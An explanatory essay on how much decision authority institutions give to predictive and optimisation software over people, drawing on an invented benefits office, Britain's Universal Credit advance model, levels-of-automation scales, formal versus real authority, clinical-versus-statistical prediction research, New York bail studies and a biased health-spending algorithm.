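# How much authority to give optimisation systems over decisions about people

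## What it means to give software authority over people

Landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers and police are among the organisations that now use software to help decide what happens to individual people, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The software scores an applicant, a tenant, a defendant or a claim, and then a person or another program acts on the score. Engineers, economists and lawyers have all studied how much of the decision the software should make, mostly using different terms.

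An *optimisation system* is software that chooses or recommends actions to score well on a stated numerical objective. It often relies on a *predictive model*, a rule, usually learned from past cases, that turns data about a person into an estimate of an outcome. *Decision authority* is the power to determine what happens to a person in a case, rather than only supply information about it. A program that prints a claimant's payment history has no decision authority, while one that stops the payment has a good deal. Most systems in use fall somewhere between, and working out where takes some effort.

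### An office with 10,000 claims

An imaginary benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. A predictive model estimates the chance that each claim is an overpayment, meaning that the office would pay more than the claimant is entitled to. The office has enough officers to review 1,000 claims a month. It can pay a claim without checking it, review it, or suspend it. In a review, an officer examines the claim and then pays, corrects or refuses it. A suspension stops payment until the claimant shows that the claim is right.

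The numbers mean that at least 9,000 claims a month will get an outcome without an officer reading them, whatever the managers think about human judgement. Paying all 9,000 would be a generous policy, but it would still settle those claims without an officer judging each one.

The office has a real counterpart in Britain. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which its official record describes as a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of each request before any money is paid. The department trained it on past fraudulent claims, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*, and staff review the requests that score above a threshold. In its fairness assessment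 of the model, DWP counts 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or a little under £600 each. That is a small sum to the department, but a claimant with no other income that month may need it to pay the rent.

Overpayment is a real problem for the department. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts benefit overpayments in 2024–25 at an estimated £9.5 billion, and the overpayment rate for Universal Credit at 9.7%, down from 12.4% the year before. The same audit found that 20% of the claims checked in one large review programme were incorrect. The other 80% were in order, so any rule for choosing whom to check also determines which honest claimants have to go through a check.

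### How a score becomes a decision

The graphic in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the process in six steps. Data from past claims go into a learning algorithm. The algorithm searches for patterns that accompany fraud or error. The resulting model scores new claims. Claims with high scores go to a human reviewer, and payment pauses in the meantime. The reviewer either releases the money or sends the claim for further investigation. The outcome goes back into the data. At the fourth step, the claimant temporarily goes without the payment before any person has read the claim, yet officials could truthfully say of such a system that a human makes the final decision.

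A decision about a claimant depends on five choices, each made by a person or a program: the data, the predictive model, the objective, the threshold and the action.

The invented office wants to know which claims are overpayments, but its files only show which claims earlier officers found to be overpayments. The recorded finding is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. If those officers looked hardest at self-employed claimants, the files will show more overpayments to self-employed people, even if their true rate is no higher, and a model trained on the files will give them higher scores. Whoever chose the files therefore has some influence over decisions on next month's claims.

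The model outputs a number such as 0.3, but the office cannot decide what to do with that number until it has chosen an *objective*, the quantity the system is built to make large or small. Suppose two offices use the same model and data to choose which of the same two claims to review. The first claim has a 60% chance of being overpaid by £50, and the second has a 10% chance of being overpaid by £2,000. An office that wants to find as many incorrect claims as possible will review the first. An office that wants to save money will review the second, because its expected overpayment is £200, compared with £30 for the first.

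The next element is the *threshold*, the score at which the action taken on a case changes. If an office has the capacity for 1,000 reviews, the natural threshold is the score of the thousandth-riskiest claim. Whether a claimant counts as "high risk" therefore depends on staffing as well as on the claim. If staff illness halves this capacity, the people ranked 501 to 1,000 are paid immediately instead of being reviewed, although nothing about their claims has changed. DWP uses a similar threshold to direct attention to claimants who may be in danger. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that software searches claimants' messages to the department for certain words and phrases, combines them with weights into a probability that the message is urgent, and flags the message if the probability passes a chosen level. Staff can still read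 messages that are not flagged, but when somebody is at risk of harm, the order in which staff read the messages may matter more than anything they do afterwards.

The last link is the action attached to the score. The office could send every case above its threshold to an officer instead of letting the software settle it, which is called *deferral*. It could also suspend all of those cases. Switching from deferral to suspension might take a one-line change to a configuration file, with no retraining and no change in accuracy, but it would shift more power over claimants to the software than most improvements to the model would.

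The phrase "automated decision" covers several ways an institution can give authority to software. The institution can let a program choose which outside records to fetch on which claimants. It can tell the program to find whatever threshold recovers the most money and reset it monthly, so that no official chooses the threshold. Or it can have people closely control the data, the objective and the threshold, and automate only the final letter.

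### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers designing cockpits and control rooms faced this difficulty well before benefits offices did. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The benefits office might automate the first two completely, with software fetching the records and computing the score, then have an officer make the choice and software carry it out.

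The same paper reprinted an older scale with ten levels and applied it mainly to choosing and acting. The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A *level of automation* is a point on such a scale, which runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting without telling anyone. The table paraphrases the ten levels as given in the 2000 paper and applies each to suspending a claim.

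| Level | What the computer does | Suspending a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows pay, review and suspend |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows review and suspend |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows suspend |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Payment stops when the officer clicks |
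| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Payment stops on Friday unless an officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Payment stops and an officer gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator on request | Payment stops; an officer who opens the file can see it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only in cases it selects | Payment stops; some cases produce a notice |
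| 10 | Acts and leaves the operator out | Payment stops and no officer hears of it |

According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted their scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never meant it as guidance for design. A single scale can still be useful. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers set limits on AI autonomy, used a five-level scale instead of the four stages because one level per task allows comparison across very different tasks. The most important boundary for authority is between the third and fourth levels, where the developer's sign-off goes from required to optional.

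But a single number leaves out a lot when an institution is making decisions about people. It combines the stages of a decision, so an office where software gathers and ranks everything before an officer chooses can get the same level as one where the officer starts from the raw file. It also combines different cases. If the benefits office pays 9,000 claims automatically and shows an officer a suggestion on the other 1,000, it operates at roughly level 7 or above for 90% of claims and at level 4 for the rest, and an average of the two would not describe how any claim was handled. The scale also omits the objective and the threshold, because an operator steering an underwater arm already knows what the arm is for.

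The scale's most important gap for this subject is that, because of its origin, it includes only an operator and a computer. A decision about a benefit also involves a claimant. Levels 7 to 9 differ in whether the computer informs the operator, not whether anyone informs the claimant. An office could run at level 1, with an officer deciding everything by hand, and still tell the claimant nothing.

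The word "level" also combines two things that *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates. Authority is which decisions a system may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. The paper is about supply chains, where software agents now reorder stock and negotiate with suppliers, but the distinction applies elsewhere too. A program that may propose suspension for any claimant in the country, but needs a signature each time, has wide authority and little autonomy. A program that corrects misspelled addresses all night with nobody watching has narrow authority and a lot of autonomy. The paper also counts interpreting and ranking information as delegated authority, although this happens well before anything resembling a decision.

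Chinese administrative history offers an old example of that last point. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Tang emperors used eunuchs of the inner court to carry military orders because the regular bureaucracy was too slow. Over time, the eunuchs gained the power to choose which reports reached the emperor, and so which problems he treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify anything to do this. A risk score that selects which of 10,000 claims enter an officer's queue plays the same role, because even an officer who carefully decides every claim in the queue has no say over the claims left out.

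### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a board, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. Each superior could overrule the proposal but doesn't, because the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same thing.

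Suppose an officer's screen reads "suspend", with a button marked "approve" and a long queue behind it. She holds the formal authority, but if she presses the button every time, the real authority lies with the software, or with whoever configured it. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why she may be acting sensibly rather than lazily.

In the model a principal has the right to choose among several projects and an agent proposes one. The principal learns the facts for herself with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises ever more steeply with effort. If she learns them, she picks the best project and gains *B*. If she does not, she approves the agent's proposal, since a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. The agent has a proposal to make with probability *e*, and his favourite project is worth on average only a fraction *α* of *B* to her. Her expected payoff is

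*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · *α* · *B* − *g*(*E*).

The gain from a little more checking is therefore (1 − *αe*) · *B*, and she checks until the extra effort offsets that gain. Software always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. If its proposals are worth 90% of the best decision, the gain is a tenth of *B*, and at 99% it is a hundredth. The better the system gets, the less reason the officer has to check, and she signs off on the errors that remain.

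Volume has the same effect. When one principal oversees *m* agents, the burden on her depends on her total effort, *m* times *E*. If the agents are software whose quality does not respond to supervision, it follows that her total effort stays fixed and is divided among the cases. Doubling the number of claims then halves the chance that she knows the facts of any one of them, though the office's statistics would show twice as many human reviews. Aghion and Tirole also show that the principal investigates less thoroughly when a decision is more urgent, and a request for an advance to cover this week's bills can hardly wait at all.

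Two features of the original model do not carry over from employees to software, and both make the office's position worse. First, Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in the principal's loss of control, because an employee who expects less interference works harder to find good projects. They show that a well-run firm will overload its managers somewhat for this reason. A scoring model does not work harder when it is supervised less, though the contractor who maintains it might, so the office loses control and gets no extra initiative from the model in return. Second, *B* measures what the decision is worth to the principal. If a wrongful suspension costs the office a few pounds in administration but makes the claimant lose a tenancy, the office will spend only a few pounds on checking, unless a rule or a right of appeal makes the claimant's loss count for the office too.

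The same reasoning applies to review after the event. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where the agent acts without prior approval and the principal may stop him later. She intervenes only when the mistake would hurt her own interests more than undoing it would. In an office that suspends automatically and reviews afterwards, errors that do the office little harm would tend to go uncorrected.

Niu finds the pattern at the Ming court, where the emperor still approved each document but the officials' draft had in effect become the decision. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to commercial language models that advise managers, and argues that a system which proposes both the options and the framing of the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. Park also adds the vendor as a layer above the office. The vendor fixes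 some of the model's behaviour in training, and although the organisation can adjust prompts and workflow and the user chooses the questions, neither can undo that training. To test this, Park gave several models 20 two-option business decisions and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation would change. For one open model, Park could compare versions from before and after the training that instils its maker's values. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The scenarios were invented. An office that trains its own scoring model controls that layer, but one that buys a model may have delegated authority to a supplier it has never thought of as a decision-maker.

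Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the superior overrules the subordinate, but warn that this count misses proposals the subordinate withholds because they expect a refusal. With software, a low count is also ambiguous, because an officer who overrules 1% of suggestions may be attentively supervising an excellent system or may have stopped reading them. To find out which, somebody has to independently check a sample of the approved cases. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is among real officials.

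So the managers of the benefits office have to say who controls the data, the objective, the threshold and the action, for which claims, and whether the person named has the time and information to decide otherwise. Writing "a human makes the final decision" into a policy does not settle this. The managers face three questions. Do any general principles for dividing authority between people and optimisation systems hold for parole and lending as well as for benefits, or does each institution have to work out the division from its own cases? What do the current rules require? What would an institution have to do to allocate authority systematically, instead of accepting whatever division came with the software?

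## When statistical prediction beats human judgement

Before the managers of the benefits office let a model decide anything, they would want to know whether it predicts overpayments better than their officers do. Social scientists have compared formulas with professionals since the 1920s, and the formulas have predicted at least as accurately nearly every time. But much of that result is due to the rules the comparisons follow.

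### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl defined and compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, a professional weighs the facts in their head to reach a judgement. In the statistical method, a rule combines the facts, based on how often the predicted outcome occurred among similar people in the past.

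In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) lists the conditions Meehl attached to the comparison between statistical rules and professional judgement. The outcome must come from a short list, such as whether a parolee reoffends. Meehl thought professionals were indispensable for open-ended questions. Both sides must work from the same fixed data, and they are judged on their average performance over many cases. The data can include an interview or a nurse's impression of a patient, if somebody has recorded it in a form the rule can use. The comparison therefore tests how well each side combines the data, and the rule may still depend on a professional to collect it.

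Many psychologists of the time rejected the idea of forecasting an individual's behaviour from group statistics. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because whether he does depends on causes in his own life. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to the medical version of this argument that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no guide either. Meehl's eventual view was closer to Hill's. He accepted that each case is unique, but treated how well group rates forecast individual cases as an open question that could be tested.

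### Parolees, students and patients

The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

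Burgess also had prison psychiatrists' forecasts for the same population. Recht gives the share of forecasts that turned out right:

| Forecaster | Right when forecasting success | Right when forecasting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points (ten or more means success) | 86% | 51% |

The details are less certain than they appear in the table. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) count three psychiatrists and 3,000 parolees, and explain that the figure of 1,000 in Meehl's book, which Recht repeats, was a mistake. They also report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the points system at predicting success, but much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the points system gave a forecast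 for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided and so avoided some of the harder cases.

Even the most accurate method was wrong about nearly half the men it marked as likely to fail, so a board that kept all of them in prison would have held many who would have stayed out of trouble.

Two later studies show how little the professionals' advantages helped. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin had college counsellors predict freshmen's grades from an aptitude score, the student's school record, personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about hobbies and home life, and an interview. An equation using only the aptitude score and school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and somewhat better for men. Wittman's 1941 scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85%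 of those who did not improve, while the psychiatrists identified 52% and 49%. Many of the scale's 30 items were impressionistic ratings of the kind the psychiatrists made every day. The staff could evidently observe patients well enough but lost accuracy when they combined their observations.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. In an earlier description of the same analysis, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 that were roughly level and 8 that favoured the professional. They counted a study as a win only if the gap was worth noticing, such as 60% of forecasts right against 50%, though Recht puts the threshold at about five percentage points. In most studies the professionals had more information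 than the formula, and in none did they have less. Their experience and training made little difference to how they fared. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, looked at 48 predictions. Recht reports that 52% favoured statistics, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinical judgement.

Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which professionals reliably beat formulas and found none. The eight studies that favoured professionals had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and the extra information the professionals had. They also argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour because formulas cost less, but that saving depends on how much upkeep the formula needs. Recht points out that prediction rules become less accurate as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although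 they lose their value within a few years. If a benefits office installs a model that performs as well as its staff and never updates it, the model may come to perform worse than they do.

There is at least one respectable counterexample. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies of patients in their first 24 hours of intensive care, and the physicians separated survivors from non-survivors better than the scoring systems did. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a forecaster predicts death for patients who die, divided by the same odds for patients who live. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scores (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). This may be because a doctor at the bedside can see things that a first-day score leaves out, though Sarbin's counsellors also saw more than their equation did and gained nothing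 from it. An institution has to compare the two on its own cases to know whether its staff predict better than a statistical score.

A different objection, from *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), is that all these studies measured the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, which reveals little about who assesses probabilities better. Suppose one officer gives a claim a 5% chance of being overpaid and another gives it 45%. Both would answer "no" if asked whether it is overpaid, so a hit rate would score them the same. But an office deciding whether to spend an hour reviewing the claim would want to know which estimate was right.

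### Why a rule scored on averages is hard to beat

Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost by definition from the conditions. Numbers from the invented benefits office can illustrate the argument.

Suppose 200 past claims look identical in the office's records, with the same household size, rent, type of work and payment history. Thirty of them were overpaid. The outcome *y* is 1 for an overpaid claim and 0 for a correct one. A forecaster gives each claim a prediction *p* and receives a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*), which is larger for worse predictions. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

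The same-data condition does the first piece of work. Nothing in the records distinguishes the 200 claims, so a forecaster who uses only the records has to give them all the same prediction. Call the recorded data *x*, the number of claims with that data *n*ₓ, and the share of them overpaid *q*ₓ, here 30/200 or 0.15. With *N* claims in all, the average penalty is a sum over the groups:

average penalty = Σₓ (*n*ₓ / *N*) · [ *q*ₓ · *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) · *S*(*p*ₓ, 0) ].

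Each group has its own bracket with its own prediction *p*ₓ, so the forecaster can minimise the brackets one at a time. The best *p*ₓ depends only on the group's outcome rate and the penalty.

If the penalty is the squared error (*p* − *y*)², known as the Brier score, the bracket equals (*p*ₓ − *q*ₓ)² + *q*ₓ(1 − *q*ₓ). The second term is fixed, and the first is zero when the prediction equals the group's rate, so the best forecast for every one of the 200 claims is 0.15. If the office counts right answers instead, the best policy is to call all 200 claims correct, which is right 170 times. An officer who knows that about 30 of the claims are bad and tries to pick them out, with nothing in the records to distinguish them, would expect to find 4 or 5 of the 30. She would be right about 149 times, fewer than the 170 from calling every claim correct.

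The rule uses last year's rates to estimate next month's, which works as long as next month's claimants resemble last year's. If they differ completely, the officer's experience is out of date as well.

Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of score fixes the best procedure. The derivation proves that the best forecasts are group rates, but not that a particular model has estimated those rates well. With four items of data on each claimant, the office might have hundreds of claims in each group, but with 400 items almost every claimant would be in a group of one. The model would then have to estimate the rate from other claimants it treats as similar, which it can do badly. Missing and uninformative records also make estimation harder.

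### The broken leg

The derivation assumes that the person making the prediction knows only the recorded data. Meehl gives an example where this assumption fails. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero, while the table still gives 90%.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice a decisive fact that a statistical table omits, such as a broken leg. He proposed recording the forecast whenever a clinician asserts that a case is different, and checking how often such forecasts come true. If they come true less often than the table's, the institution should ignore the assertions, however confident they sound. He wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word." Grove and Meehl also oppose using both methods together. When an officer and a formula disagree about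 a claim, the office can act on only one of them.

This is hard to fault as advice about forecasting, but it relies on an average score that treats every error alike. Suppose that 20 of the office's 10,000 claims contain a broken leg, such as a claimant whose earnings doubled on paper because an employer paid two months' wages at once. An officer who catches all 20 but makes one extra mistake per hundred on the rest finishes about 80 errors behind the model, so her average score is clearly worse. Yet the model's mistake on one of those 20 claims may lead to an eviction, while her extra mistakes might be unnecessary phone calls. The office could penalise the worse errors more heavily, and the derivation would still hold with the new *S*. But somebody would have to decide how much worse an eviction is than an unnecessary phone call, which past data cannot settle.

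Recht also points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits to the person in front of them that the score leaves out, and that a contest scored on averages doesn't count this in their favour. Such a contest also doesn't show that they use their discretion well.

### Bail in New York

By the 2010s economists had far more data and much better methods than Burgess, and they used them to study pretrial release. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and that decision depends heavily on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of about 758,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 to train a model to make this forecast and to compare its choices with the judges'.

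Comparisons between judges and models are incomplete because court records show whether a released defendant committed a crime or missed his court date, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Economists and computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome. It can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose judges jail some young men with light records because of something they see in the courtroom, perhaps a threat to a witness. The released young men with light records are then the safer ones, and a model trained on them will rate the jailed ones as safe too.

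Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released, by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict judge releases 800. The outcomes for all of the lenient judge's 900 are on record, so the researchers can have the model pick the riskiest 100 of them and treat those as jailed. That leaves 800 people, the same number as the strict judge released. If the model's 800 committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 800, the model chose the extra 100 to jail better than the strict judge did.

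The method cannot test the effect of releasing people whom even lenient judges jail. To simulate their release, the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records, then check how the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than expected from their records.

In one simulation, ranking defendants by the model's prediction cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The researchers also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. They checked these outcomes because judges might have been trying to prevent violence or reduce racial inequality,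 in which case the model could have beaten them only on a goal they did not have.

These are the best-known numbers in favour of giving such models authority, but they come from a simulation. No judge followed the ranking, and judges who do see scores often override them. A later paper by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, also on New York, gives a more uneven picture of the judges. He estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share may be higher, but much of the gain could still come from correcting a minority of judges, in which case a court might do nearly as well by identifying them.

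The result also depends on which people the algorithm is compared with. Dressel and Farid found that lay people predicted reoffending as accurately as algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but on three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate. The gap was especially wide when participants did not immediately learn whether each answer was right, and judges do not learn this immediately either. The algorithms were also more accurate when both they and the participants had more information. Sarbin's equation had similarly done no worse than counsellors with thick files.

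### Language models and interviewers

Burgess's method could be done by hand, whereas current models can read a case file or hold a conversation. As Recht observes, this widens what counts as recorded data. The groups in the derivation therefore become finer. A benefits model that can read a claimant's letters might detect the two months' wages.

The largest recent field experiment tested AI as a way to collect information for human decision-makers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm and randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of applicants who started work by 18%, and retention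 after 30 days by 17%. The higher retention is evidence that the recruiters had not simply become more generous. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, about 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality, and about half had expected worse retention.

People chose the staff in every arm of this experiment, so it does not prove that AI chooses staff better than people do. Meehl expected professionals to make the observations and a formula to combine them, but here the AI gathered the observations and professionals combined them, which is the step at which professionals did worst in the older studies. The experiment does not show whether a formula using the AI interviews would have done better still.

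Studies of language models as decision-makers mostly measure whether the models agree with people, not whether they decide better. *Street-Level AI* (2025) gave language models pairs of homeless households, asked which should get priority for help, and compared the answers with those of lay people in an earlier experiment by Kube and colleagues. Some of those people favoured the more vulnerable household, and others favoured the one that help would benefit more. When the models had only the raw data, without predicted outcomes, their choices resembled the lay people's, which suggests that the models may find vulnerability and outcomes as hard to judge as lay people do. But lay people are not caseworkers, and resembling either group would not show that the right households get help, because a model that copied people perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

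*Judge AI* (2026) reviews similar work in law, including a study by Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), which found that language models beat human experts at predicting the outcomes of appeals in Brazil's federal courts. These predictions can be checked against the courts' rulings, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the ruling was right. *Judge AI* also warns that many studies compare models with students or research assistants, who may be poor stand-ins for experienced decision-makers.

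A more sophisticated model can also fail to improve on group rates. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge of crime would help it predict reoffending from ordinary columns of data about defendants. Once the researchers had sorted the defendants into ten groups with a random forest, a conventional method that averages many decision trees, the language model's predictions explained no further variation in reoffending. Earlier research had linked prior history to reoffending, but that link was absent among these defendants, and knowledge of the criminology literature could not replace knowledge of the local rates.

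None of these 2025 and 2026 studies compares a current model with working professionals on the same files, with each deciding alone, and then tracks what happened to the people. The long record of research since Burgess gives good reason to expect the model to predict better in such a trial when the outcome is clear and the records are complete. That expectation is still untested for any particular office, but the office can test it fairly easily. A court cannot release defendants at random to find out who would have reoffended, but a benefits office that carries out 1,000 reviews a month can use 50 of them for claims drawn at random, whatever their scores. If officers record their own forecasts for those claims before the review, the office can compare the model's accuracy with theirs and check how accurate the model is on claims that its scores would normally exclude from review.

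If the model outperforms the officers, the managers have good grounds for letting it choose which claims to review, and for asking any officer who wants to reorder the queue to show a record of successful hunches. They do not yet have grounds for letting it suspend payments. Suppose that 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims are overpaid, and that no officer could draw up a better list. Suspending them all would still stop the money of 700 people who had claimed correctly, and outperforming the officers does not make that acceptable or unacceptable. The comparison also covers only recorded overpayments, which are a proxy for the real ones.

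## Whether the system optimises the right thing

Even if the managers of the benefits office had a perfect forecast of true overpayments, rather than recorded ones, they could not tell from it whether a review, a suspension or a phone call would do the most good.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise seven objections to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide what happens to that person. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The objections concern poor proxies, the gap between forecasting and intervening, differences between populations, the limits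 of predicting people's lives, unequal errors between groups, the cost of letting people contest decisions, and gaming. They conclude that developers should have to justify any such system before it is used.

### Health spending and health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial algorithms help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

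The algorithm predicted health care costs, which hospitals already have in their billing records. But costs were a poor guide to need, because unequal access to care had held down spending on the Black patients. They had 58% more active chronic conditions than the white patients (an average of 1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

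Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a given score meant the same state of health for both groups. If *H* is health and *R* is the risk score, an unbiased algorithm would satisfy

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white].

At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have closed this gap, because a perfect one would have exactly reproduced the difference in spending between equally sick Black and white patients.

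To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap. NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes how they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was but doesn't predict what a new model would achieve. In a separate test, they kept the data and method but changed the target from cost to an index combining predicted cost with predicted health. This reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score by 84%.

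The new target is still a proxy. A chronic condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

### What an intervention changes

The health systems also assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most from the programme. A better measure of need does not test that assumption. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between need and benefit using two possible outcomes for each person: *Y*(0) without the intervention and *Y*(1) with it. *X* is what the institution knows about the person. If *Y* is something bad, an institution that targets on risk chooses people with a high E[*Y*(0) | *X*], while one that targets on effect chooses the people with the largest expected reduction in harm, E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) |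 *X*].

Suppose the benefits office can phone some claimants to remind them to report a change in earnings. Ann has an 80% chance of forgetting without a call and a 75% chance with one. Ben's chance falls from 40% to 10%. If the office calls the people most likely to forget, it will choose Ann, although calling Ben would prevent six times as many missed reports on average. The office's records can't show what the same person would do both with and without a call. To estimate how much calls help, the office would have to assign them at random for a while, or assume that its files contain everything that influenced who got one.

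A forecast is sometimes enough to make a decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella's effect is known and it does not change the weather. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug will do for this patient. The umbrella example comes from a 2015 paper by Kleinberg and others, who thought that many policy problems resembled it. Wang and colleagues reply that they have never come across a real policy problem like it.

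They may be too strict. Choosing claims for review is close to the umbrella problem, because a review does not change whether a claim was overpaid, and the officer will usually find out whether it was. Suspending a claim is more like prescribing the drug. The claimant could lose their home, and the chance of overpayment does not measure that risk.

A person's risk can be unrelated to how much an intervention helps them. American states score unemployment insurance claimants by how likely they are to exhaust their benefits, and require those with high scores to use employment services. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by the economist Dan Black and co-authors, which found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

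Liu and colleagues also examined Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used risk scores to recommend supervised release before trial, under conditions such as electronic monitoring. They estimated that supervision was slightly better at preventing missed court dates among riskier defendants, but that on average it had a larger effect for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic ones. Assigning supervision by its estimated effect would therefore put more white defendants under supervision. That would favour them if supervision means seeing a counsellor, but not if it means wearing an ankle monitor.

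There are still good reasons to target help by risk. Many people think that those in the worst position have the strongest claim to help, even if somebody else would gain more from it. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit. But an institution that targets by risk for moral reasons should say so, rather than present the choice as efficient.

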